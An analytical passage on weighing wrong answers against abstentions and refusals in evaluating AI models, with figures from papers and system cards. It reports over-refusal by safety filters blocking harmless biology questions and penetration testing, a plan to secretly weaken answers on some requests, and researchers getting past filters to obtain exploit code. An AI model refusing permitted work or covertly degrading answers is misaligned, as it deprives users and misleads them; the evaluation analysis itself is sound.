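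Twenty models took the test. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62%, but Gemini had the higher overall score (0.82 against 0.73). GPT-5.6 Sol did better in subjects where the average weight of an error was low, and lost more in subjects where it was high. However, half of the test questions are ones a model should decline, and Gemini declined 92% of these, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini's lead is therefore only partly due to the different weights of errors.

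Some wrong answers to the same question are worse than others, which a single weight per question can't capture. For example, overstating an elevator's load limit is more dangerous than understating it. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) rated each answer from 0 for correct to 4 for a confident fabrication. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both gave wrong answers 58.6% of the time, but in curves fitted to their most severe errors, each extra point of severity made errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. The size of such differences is uncertain, because a simpler measure, the share of errors rated 3 or higher, ranked the 21 models very differently from the curves.

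Wang's scale measures how false an answer is, not how much harm it does. An invented acronym could score 4 while a load limit that is slightly too high scores 1. A good harm weight would combine the severity of the error with the stakes of the question.

AI judges make such ratings affordable, but their ratings need checking against people's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, single human raters in Wang's study agreed at 0.66 and single AI judges at 0.37. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) found that AI judges and people can also disagree about which kinds of error matter. People's ratings of wrong colors differed by 20 points from their ratings of the reference type of error, while GPT-4o's differed by 2. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may do better, which an evaluator can check by having people rate a sample.

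### What an unanswered question costs

An abstention can do very little harm. Someone who wants the capital of a country can search for it in seconds. In other cases the delay causes most of the harm, and decisions about tuberculosis show how much this can change a threshold. De Rooij and colleagues describe a South African study that presented doctors with imaginary patients who had HIV and might also have tuberculosis. The doctors' choices implied a treatment threshold of 79.6% for a stable hospital patient, 3.4% for an unstable one, and close to zero for an unstable patient who might have tuberculous meningitis. If treating corresponds to answering, the harm weight is 3.9 for the stable patient and 0.04 for the unstable patient without suspected meningitis.

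Lei and colleagues subtract 2 points for each needless refusal, reasoning that the user will then need customer support or another system. A correct answer earns 1 point. When a wrong answer loses 8 points, the refusal penalty lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 89% to 67%. The 2-point penalty is an assumption, and a company could replace it with a figure based on its own support costs.

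People who don't get an answer may turn to a worse source. If they will believe whatever they find there, and it is right 60% of the time, the model should answer whenever it is more than 60% likely to be right, which corresponds to an L of 1.5. This holds however harmful a wrong answer is, because a wrong answer does the same harm from either source. An evaluator can find the weight in such a case by measuring the accuracy of the source people use next, which is easier than asking people about their values. If people would instead consult an expert or drop the question, the harm of a wrong answer affects the weight again.

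People also dislike refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 general-knowledge questions each, with prepared answers attributed to an AI system. Depending on the group, the system refused none, 2 or 4 of the questions, and half of the remaining answers were wrong. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then with wrong ones, and least with refusals, although they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

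The reported differences imply average satisfaction ratings of roughly 3.8 for correct answers, 3.0 for wrong ones and 1.4 for refusals. These ratings shouldn't be treated as a measure of value, because the participants didn't act on the answers and so never suffered the consequences of a false one. Treating them that way would give a harm weight of about −0.7, meaning the model should always answer. The result is also a concern for developers who train models on users' ratings, since training on them can reward guessing.

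The same experiment showed little sign that refusals damage trust in the system. Overall ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups, although people who strongly dislike uncertainty preferred the system that never refused. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 when the system refused twice, but made no significant difference when it refused four times. Refusals also didn't lead people to consider the system's other answers more accurate. Each participant saw at most four refusals in about 17 minutes, so a longer experiment might show a larger effect on trust.

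### Hedged and partial answers

A model can also give an answer and say that it isn't sure. Kalai and colleagues say that the division into correct, wrong and abstaining is deliberately simple, and they would like tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) explains that a reader who notices a hedge and discounts a false statement is in a different position from one who acts on a confident falsehood, but both errors get the same label.

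To add hedged answers as a fourth outcome, an evaluator has to know how readers respond to them. Let H₁ and H₂ be the shares of questions with correct and wrong hedged answers, and k₁ and k₂ the shares of readers who rely on each kind. If C and W now count only unhedged answers, then:

net benefit = C − L × W + k₁ × H₁ − L × k₂ × H₂

Hedged answers count as ordinary answers if readers ignore every hedge (k₁ = k₂ = 1), and as abstentions if readers discard every hedged answer (k₁ = k₂ = 0).

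The benefit of hedging depends on whether models hedge the answers that are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and three quarters of all wrong answers had no hedge. This implies that, of every 1,000 answers, about 62 were correct and hedged and 110 were wrong and hedged. If hedging made half of readers disregard an answer, readers overall would lose the equivalent of 31 correct answers and avoid 55 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if L is above 0.56. Hedging would not affect the other 334 wrong answers, which had no hedge.

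Little is known about k₁ and k₂. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested whether people accepted an AI partner's statements. When the researchers hedged only statements they knew to be wrong, acceptance of correct statements hardly changed (79% without hedging and 74% with it). When the AI system hedged according to its own uncertainty, it marked 29 wrong statements and 13 correct ones. Acceptance then fell by 16 percentage points for the wrong statements it had marked and by 18 points for correct statements overall. Neither fall was statistically significant. If a larger study confirmed them, poorly placed hedges would also make people doubt correct statements. Until then, an evaluator can calculate net benefit twice, counting hedged answers first as answers and then as abstentions, and check whether the conclusion changes.

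Partial answers are easier to score because each claim can be scored separately. In *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a medical language model summarized clinical records. The system withheld the 20% of the output with the weakest support in the source and flagged it for a clinician. This raised the share of faithful statements from 61.7% in the full output to 72.6% in what remained. If the 20% refers to sentences, the system withheld about 16 unfaithful and 4 faithful sentences out of every 100, so withholding breaks even at an L of only 0.22.

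That calculation assumes the remaining sentences are as useful as before. A summary that lists a patient's drugs but withholds a correct sentence about an allergy could lead a doctor to prescribe something dangerous, even though every sentence left in it is true. The evaluator would then have to count the shortened summary as a wrong answer, unless the doctor can see that something is missing.

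## Refusals: how the share of harmful requests changes the verdict

In the examples so far, an intervention's gains and losses came from the same set of questions. When a developer makes a model refuse more, the gains come from harmful requests and the losses from harmless ones. The change reduces harmful compliance, where the model carries out a request it should have refused, such as a request to write ransomware. But it also increases over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless request, such as a student's question about how ransomware spreads.

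Developers therefore test a model on two separate sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and report a rate for each. An evaluator can't combine the two rates until someone supplies q, the share of harmful requests in real use:

gain = q × (fall in harmful compliance) × L − (1 − q) × (rise in over-refusal)

The harm weight L is now the number of helpful answers to harmless requests that one would give up to prevent one harmful answer. The intervention breaks even at

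L = [(1 − q)/q] × (rise in over-refusal)/(fall in harmful compliance)

Take an invented intervention that lowers harmful compliance from 10% to 4% and raises over-refusal from 2% to 5%.

| Harmful requests in real use | Harmful answers avoided per million requests | Extra harmless requests refused | Break-even harm weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (equal sets) | 30,000 | 15,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 6,000 | 27,000 | 4.5 |
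| 1 in 100 | 600 | 29,700 | 49.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 29,970 | about 500 |

The model and its test results are the same in every row. When half the requests are harmful, the intervention is worthwhile if preventing a harmful answer is worth at least half as much as giving a helpful one. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, preventing a harmful answer has to be worth about 500 helpful answers.

Adding the two rates doesn't show whether the intervention is a net improvement, because they are shares of two groups of different sizes. The net reclassification improvement has the same flaw. The sum falls from 12% to 9% whatever the mix of requests, but giving the rates equal weight amounts to setting L at (1 − q)/q, which is 1 when half of all requests are harmful and 999 when one in 1,000 is. A weight of 999 may be too low if the request is for help with a weapon, and is surely too high if it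 is for a rude limerick.

The share of harmful requests also depends on how people react to a refusal, since someone with a harmful aim may try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If an intervention cut the chance per attempt to 4%, that figure would fall to 56%. The intervention would reduce harmful answers per request by 60%, but it would reduce the number of persistent people who succeed by only about a third. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate why the reduction per request can differ from the reduction per person.

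### The two rates in Anthropic's system cards

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports both rates for several models, using prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. It tests each model through the programming interface (API) that developers use, with no system prompt, and in its consumer chatbot, where a system prompt tells the model how to handle risky subjects. Comparing the two settings shows how the measured rates differ with and without the system prompt. In the table, harmful compliance is 100% minus the published rate of harmless responses.

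| Model | Harmful compliance, without and with the prompt | Over-refusal, without and with the prompt | Break-even L, equal sets | Break-even L, 1 harmful request in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33%, 0.47% | 0%, 0.34% | 0.07 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66%, 1.46% | 0.09%, 0.47% | 0.17 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06%, 0.46% | 0.01%, 0.59% | 0.22 | 220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33%, 0.80% | 0.59%, 1.54% | 0.38 | 380 |

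Fable 5.1 gets the best trade-off between safety and helpfulness from its system prompt, partly because it had the most room to improve. Without the prompt, it complied with harmful requests more often than the other three models and refused no harmless ones.

Whether 70 helpful answers is too much to give up depends on what counts as a harmful answer. Anthropic grades strictly. Much of Fable 5.1's harmful compliance concerned illegal drugs, and many of the answers graded as harmful discouraged drug use. In one case, the model declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely. Giving up 70 helpful answers seems worthwhile to prevent a working piece of ransomware, but excessive to prevent the injection answer, which might even protect someone who was going to inject anyway.

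The harmless prompts aren't typical either. They deal with sensitive subjects, while most real requests are about things like spreadsheets and recipes, which a model hardly ever refuses. An evaluator can allow for this by replacing 1 − q in the formula with b, the share of all requests that are harmless but sensitive. If b is 2% and q is 0.1%, Fable 5.1's break-even weight drops from 70 to 1.4. An evaluator therefore most needs to know the ratio of sensitive harmless requests to harmful ones. A developer could estimate this ratio from real traffic. Anthropic already uses a language model to grade samples of real cybersecurity traffic when testing its filters, with a method that protects users' privacy.

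The break-even weight, meaning how much a harmful response must count relative to an over-refusal for the system prompt to break even, also depends on the type of test. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, the prompt lowered Fable 5.1's rate of harmful responses from 0.7% to zero and raised over-refusal from zero to 0.45%. With equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, the break-even weight is 0.64. In longer conversations, with another model playing the user, the share containing an inappropriate response fell from 40% to 6%. If over-refusal rose by the same 0.45 points there, the break-even weight would be about 0.01. The margins of error on the conversation figures are wide, at 14 and 7 points, but too small to explain the drop.

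### The filters on Claude Fable

Those tests left out the classifiers used with Claude Fable in everyday use, which are smaller AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs. They look for offensive cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, and a few tasks in building frontier language models. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user of the switch. Developers using the API got no answer to a flagged request unless they had set up this fallback themselves.

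At launch, Anthropic said that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption and not a false-positive rate. But the two rates are nearly the same unless harmful sessions are common. If the filters triggered in 5% of sessions and one session in 1,000 was harmful, at least 98% of the interrupted sessions were harmless.

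The over-refusal rate doesn't capture this disruption. Anthropic's June system card reports an over-refusal rate of 0.49% for Fable 5 in the chatbot with the filters and model switching turned on, the same as for Opus 4.8. This is probably because a harmless request sent to Opus still gets an answer, so it doesn't count as a refusal.

Anthropic's own term, "false positive", is also narrower than over-refusal. It covers only blocks that the company didn't intend. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

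| Category | Example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized attacks that look for weaknesses) | Block until the company can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches | Allow |

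A hired penetration tester loses a useful answer even when the filter works as intended, and an evaluator should count that loss. The blocks in the third category are also deliberate. They are part of what Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin", a set of probably harmless requests that the filters block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. SC Media quotes an IBM security researcher who complained that Fable refused even to read a blog post.

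*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, put 120 exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The filters blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine, but none of the 60 on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The overall block rate of 36% depends on which subjects the tester chose. If 3% of someone's questions came from the four affected subjects, the filters would block about 2% of all their questions, so the result is compatible with Anthropic's figure of under 5%.

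*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August the company retrained the filter, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. This doesn't show that Anthropic had lowered its harm weight, because the new filter is better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones and can let more through at the same weight.

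An earlier change improved safety much less. In June, Amazon researchers got past the filters and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The drop in harmful compliance overstates the filter's benefit, because every other model that Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. The harm weight should include only the harm that an answer adds beyond what the person could do with help from elsewhere, which was close to zero here. If Anthropic's account is right, the new filter's main benefit was probably that it helped get the model back online.

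In Anthropic's own test, the cybersecurity filters on the September version, Fable 5.1, flagged every harmful request. Anthropic says they produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but still more than those on Opus 5, which is less capable in cybersecurity. The company again chose a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking. That is consistent with the formula, since a more capable model can do more damage with each harmful answer.

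### What a weaker answer is worth

If a harmless request goes to a weaker model instead of being refused, the user loses only part of the value of Fable's answer. That part is 1 − f, where f is the value of the weaker model's answer as a share of the value of Fable's.

Testing organizations had to make a similar choice when they scored Fable 5. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index fell back to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. Artificial Analysis counted Opus's answers as Fable's, and Fable came first. Another testing company, Vals AI, published two sets of scores:

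| Test | Opus's answers counted | Blocked requests counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On the science test, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. The first column applies to people who use Anthropic's apps, and the second to developers who haven't set up the fallback. Neither column measures what the model could do without filters.

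The difference on the science test implies that Opus correctly answered about 38% of all the questions after the filters had stopped Fable from answering them. For exam questions like these, f must be close to 1. It is lower for long, difficult jobs. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of such jobs, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled without a fallback, while Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 15.8%. If the two figures cover comparable tasks, f is about 0.7.

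In the invented example with one harmful request in 1,000, suppose the extra 3% of harmless requests go to a weaker model with f = 0.7. The break-even weight then falls from 500 to 150. But the weaker model also receives the harmful requests. If its answers to them did a fifth as much harm as the stronger model's, the fallback would prevent only four fifths of the harm, and the break-even weight would rise to about 190.

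Anthropic calls a fallback to a weaker model "a far better experience than an outright refusal", which is surely true for most users. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and that the original message may then trigger the filter again. A file or a search result can trigger it too. Because one flag can affect several answers, an evaluator should count the answers affected rather than the number of times the filter fires.

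The user also needs to know about the switch. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's original plan to secretly make Fable less effective on requests about building frontier language models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but soon replaced it with a visible fallback. A secretly weakened answer can be worse than a refusal, because the user may rely on it and has no reason to look elsewhere.

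The loss from a fallback also depends on the alternative. A biologist who gets Opus is worse off than with an unfiltered Fable, but no worse off than if Fable's release had been delayed. People with other questions are better off than they would be under a delay.

### Fixed limits and their price

When the possible harm is a catastrophe, there is a good case for not weighing it against lost helpfulness at all. Suppose that one request in 10 million comes from someone trying to build a biological weapon. A filter stops that request and sends 3% of the others to a weaker model, whose answers are worth 70% as much (f = 0.7). Users then lose the equivalent of 90,000 helpful answers for each dangerous request stopped. If a helpful answer is worth $1 and an attack would do $10 billion of damage, the filter is worthwhile when answering the dangerous request would raise the chance of an attack by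 more than about 1 in 110,000. Nobody knows whether the real figure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, so a calculation that looks precise depends on a guess. Many people would also object to weighing deaths against lost chatbot answers.

The alternative is to set a limit on harmful compliance and minimize over-refusal within that limit. Statisticians do the same in the Neyman-Pearson approach, which caps one kind of error and minimizes the other. Anthropic's "prohibited use" category resembles such a limit, since Anthropic aims to block everything in it while acknowledging that defenders regularly use some of the same techniques.

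But setting a limit also implies a judgment about how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Suppose a developer can choose among three filter settings, and one request in 1,000 is harmful.

| Setting | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Extra refusals for each further harmful answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 4% | 5% | – |
| Medium | 2% | 8% | 1,500 |
| Strict | 1% | 20% | 12,000 |

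A developer who sets the limit at 2% will choose the medium setting, and so acts as if preventing one harmful answer is worth between 1,500 and 12,000 helpful ones. If only one request in 100,000 is harmful, the same limit implies that preventing one harmful answer is worth between 150,000 and 1.2 million helpful ones. So a company that applies one limit to all its products values the same harm very differently from one product to another.

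Under a limit of zero, no gain in helpfulness could justify even one harmful response. No useful model is likely to meet that limit against determined attackers, because a developer can enforce it on a test set but not on everything that people will try. One of Anthropic's outside testers found that Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's harmful single requests about cyberattacks, even when the tester used 30 publicly known techniques for getting past safeguards. But Anthropic reports in the June system card that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a technique that worked on single requests within a few hours.

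Limits can still be justified despite this reply. If every plausible harm weight for help with biological weapons is far above 12,000, the developer can reject the medium setting without knowing the exact figure. A limit is also easier for outsiders to check, and harder for a company to relax gradually when customers complain. Advice on safer drug use is different, because reasonable weights lie on both sides of the break-even point. A developer who sets a strict limit there avoids an argument about the weight, but people who need the advice don't get it.

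Developers can also apply different policies to different users. Anthropic keeps strong filters on its public model but lets organizations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for access to Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Vetting changes q, the share of harmful requests. If it lowered q from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the break-even weight in the first example would rise from 500 to 50,000, and a filter that makes sense for the public could be wrong for the vetted group. However, a dangerous person who passed the vetting would have a more capable model with fewer filters, so L would also be higher for that group.

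## Whether to tell the model the harm weight

An evaluator who has chosen a harm weight can apply it only when scoring answers, or can also state it in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues call the first a closed rubric and the second an open rubric. In their open-rubric prompts for a 75% threshold, each question comes with an instruction to abstain if the answer is less than 75% likely to be correct, and a note that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. When the harm weight is zero, the instruction is instead to never abstain and to make a best guess.

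### The case for each rubric

A model with an answer that is 70% likely to be right should give it if the harm weight L is 1 but withhold it if L is 3. If the prompt doesn't state the weight, no single policy is right in both cases, so a closed test partly measures whether the model's tendency to answer or withhold happens to match the evaluator's weight. Kalai and colleagues compare this with a school exam, where students know how the teacher will mark wrong answers and guess accordingly.

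They also argue that open rubrics would remove a reason for developers to prefer models that guess. Only one of the ten influential tests they reviewed gave any credit for "I don't know", and it gave very little. They would rather add stated penalties to these tests than create more hallucination tests, because developers pay most attention to the well-known scores. A cautious model would then score no lower on accuracy, as long as it guesses when the prompt tells it to.

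The best argument for a closed rubric is that it is closer to real use, where people rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks about an elevator's load limit expects a model to treat the question as serious without being given a scoring rule. A closed test with a separate harm weight for each question could measure whether the model does this, but an open test can't because its prompt states the weight. This argument matters less for a company that builds a product on a model, since the company can put the harm weight in the system prompt so that its customers don't have to state it.

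### The consistency check with an open rubric

The decision curves for the consistency check used answers to closed prompts. With open prompts, the check improved all four models' scores at every harm weight that Kalai and colleagues tested (0, 1, 3 and 9), including 0, where it had lowered the scores with closed prompts.

At L = 0, the prompt forbids abstaining, so instead of withholding answers, the check was changed to pick the better of the system's two answers. This raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. The result shows that a second answer can be useful even when errors carry no penalty, but not that the original check stops reducing accuracy once the prompt states the rule.

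At L = 1 the check was the same in both versions, so the scores show how much each change contributes:

| Model | No check, weight not stated | No check, weight stated | Check, weight not stated | Check, weight stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

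For Grok 4, stating the weight in the prompt helped about as much as the check did, and it didn't require a second answer. The check also helped less when the prompt stated the weight. The check's gain in score fell from 0.19 to 0.04 for Grok 4 and from 0.23 to 0.12 for GPT-5. A company that already states the weight in its prompts would therefore overestimate the value of the check if it relied on a test that omitted the weight.

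At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models without the check scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. Since the models were given the stakes in an open rubric, they either overestimated their chances of being right or didn't apply the rule.

### A cautious model and a bold one

Kalai and colleagues also compared two smaller OpenAI models on the same questions, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini.

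| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, closed | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, closed | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, open with L = 0 | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, open with L = 0 | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the closed test, o4-mini gives 4.6 more correct answers per 100 questions than GPT-5-mini, but also 56 more wrong ones. The break-even harm weight (L) is 4.6/56.0 = 0.08, so GPT-5-mini is the better model for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twelfth as much harm as a correct answer does good. GPT-5-mini is better than no model only up to L = 0.77. In earlier figures from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the break-even weight for a similar comparison is 0.04.

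When the prompt set no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and overtook o4-mini. On the closed test, o4-mini had been more accurate because it was more willing to guess, despite having slightly less knowledge. To compare the knowledge of two models that abstain at different rates, an evaluator has to make both guess.

When GPT-5-mini guessed instead of abstaining, its correct answers rose by 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9 points, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. Abstaining on those questions was better than guessing for anyone with a harm weight above about 0.10.

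But the open test with L = 0 would mislead someone choosing a model for users who don't state a harm weight. The models' error rates in that test were almost equal, at 76.7% and 79.3%, but o4-mini gave nearly four times as many false answers when no harm weight was stated.

Rankings can also reverse at more ordinary harm weights. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) recalculated published results for four groups of models and found eight pairs whose order reversed at some harm weight below 2.3. In one pair, a model with 16% accuracy ranked above one with 39% once the harm weight passed 0.83.

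### Do models respond to the stated penalty?

The case for open rubrics assumes that models can adjust to what the prompt says. Kalai and colleagues report some adjustment. In all cases but one, models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher. Other researchers have found that models adjust much less.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) gave 11 leading models of the time school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions. The prompts allowed "I don't know" as an answer and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, whatever the penalty. At a penalty of 100, a model that always answers and is wrong 10% of the time scores 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = −9.1 points per question.

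The ten-model experiment by Wang and colleagues had a similar result with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty either, which is correct, since a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But at penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, only 12% to 62% of each model's decisions matched the answering rule applied to its own stated confidence. Explicitly telling the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

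*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) got a larger response with a single prompt that asked for a confidence value, listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and announced the points for each outcome. The points were 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. When a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess to check whether the withheld answer would have been right.

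With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of a set of factual questions instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right, so the prompt improves the net benefit at any harm weight above about 0.3. But the announced points imply a harm weight of (1 + 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 2.3, at which the model still scores about −0.10, lower than if it always abstained.

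Zong and colleagues then changed one of the announced points at a time to an extreme value. We can compare GPT-5 mini's behavior with the threshold that each set of points implies:

| Points for correct, wrong, abstaining | Implied threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, −1, 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
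| 1, −1, 40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold changed almost nothing. A high reward for abstaining did change the model's behavior, but the model kept answering even when abstaining earned 40 times as much as a correct answer. It seems to have reacted to the suggestion that abstaining is good rather than compared its confidence with a threshold.

The wording of the prompt has a similar effect on small open models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using Kalai and colleagues' wording. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line in place, and also lowered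 it slightly without the line.

A model could follow the rule and still have a flat abstention rate if it considered nearly all its answers either certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Moon therefore looked for decisions that no beliefs about its answers could explain, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one. Without the extra line, models made such decisions on 13.5% of the questions on average, and one model did so on 40%.

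*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removes the correct option from multiple-choice questions, so that abstaining is always best. It varies both the stated penalty and the instruction about abstaining. According to Moon's summary, the instruction affected abstention more than the size of the penalty did.

These findings are hard to reconcile fully with those of Kalai and colleagues. Differences in prompt wording can't be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold directly, whereas a model told only about a penalty has to work the threshold out. But they got similar results in a small test that stated penalties instead, and Moon's models barely responded to the same direct wording. Kalai and colleagues also used models that were more capable than most of those in the other studies. Moon cites another experiment, by Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in which large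 models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was only 10%.

Moon's experiment, the newest, used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the others tested leading models from early 2026 or earlier. An evaluator working with a current leading model should test how it responds to being told the harm weight instead of assuming either result.

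### Confidence that the model doesn't use

Moon separates three things a model needs to follow a stated threshold. It must have the option to abstain, it must have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and it must compare that estimate with the threshold. A prompt that invites abstention provides only the option to abstain.

Models can have information about their own reliability that they don't use when deciding whether to answer. Wang and colleagues' method of discarding low-confidence answers also raised all ten models' average scores on the graduate-level science questions. Moon similarly asked each model whether its answer was correct, adjusted these ratings to match its actual accuracy, and withheld answers rated below the threshold. The small models then answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. With the "I abstain" line, they had answered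 7% to 9% at all three thresholds.

Moon tested the comparison step alone by giving each model a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, then asking whether to give that answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, the small models averaged 0.04. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46. But when it answered questions in the usual way with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstentions by only 3.4 points.

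Another possible explanation, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model's stated confidence may not match the estimate it acts on. Its decisions could then be more consistent than they look. The practical advice for the operator is the same either way, because a separate program can apply the threshold without relying on the model to do so. That program still needs suitable data. When Moon adjusted the ratings using one set of trivia questions and applied the same adjustment to a set about more obscure facts, the system did worse at the 75% threshold than it would have by always abstaining.

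### Training instead of telling

Developers can also train the harm weight into a model. Mohamadi and colleagues trained six copies of a small model on logic puzzles, each with a different penalty for a wrong answer (0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20). They prompted the copies to say "I don't know" when they lacked confidence, but didn't state the penalty in the prompt. They then scored each copy at every penalty.

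The copy trained without a penalty scored 0.84 when wrong answers lost no points and −2.36 when each lost 20 points. The copy trained with a penalty of 5 scored 0.66 and 0.55. These scores imply that the first copy answered 16% of the puzzles wrongly and the second 0.6%. The second is therefore better once L, the penalty per wrong answer, exceeds about 1.2. In general, each copy did best at penalties near the one used in its training. An operator could therefore keep several models and pick one to suit the stakes, rather than rely on a single model to adapt. According to Moon, when the same researchers trained a single model with the penalty in its prompt, it responded only weakly to the penalty.

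A large training penalty can also stop a model from answering, as happened to the copy trained with a penalty of 20. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) explains this with a small model that got 70% of its answers to school mathematics problems right. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining earn the same average score when the penalty is 2.34. With a penalty of 2.9, the model needed 75% accuracy for answering to score better than abstaining. Its accuracy quickly rose above that during training, so it still answered 94% of the problems. With a penalty of 9.4, it needed 90% but reached only 77% to 80%, and within 80 training steps it had almost stopped answering the training problems. A very low error rate after such training may just mean that the model has learned to say "I don't know" to everything.

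Moon tried to teach a model to follow the threshold stated in the prompt, training it on thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold that it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered more questions at lower thresholds, as intended. However, when asked to reply in a few words, both versions answered more than 90% of questions at a threshold of 75%, up from 5% or less.

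### Two tests of an intervention

An evaluator can measure how an intervention changes the model's fixed behavior or how it changes how well the model follows stated stakes. Measuring fixed behavior calls for a closed test with prompts like those of real users. Running the test once before the intervention and once after is enough to draw the decision curves.

The second calls for open tests at two or more harm weights, because one weight can't show whether the model adapts. Here are two invented models:

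| | Correct and wrong, told L = 1 | Correct and wrong, told L = 9 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 and 0.20 | 0.30 and 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Model B | 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.50 |

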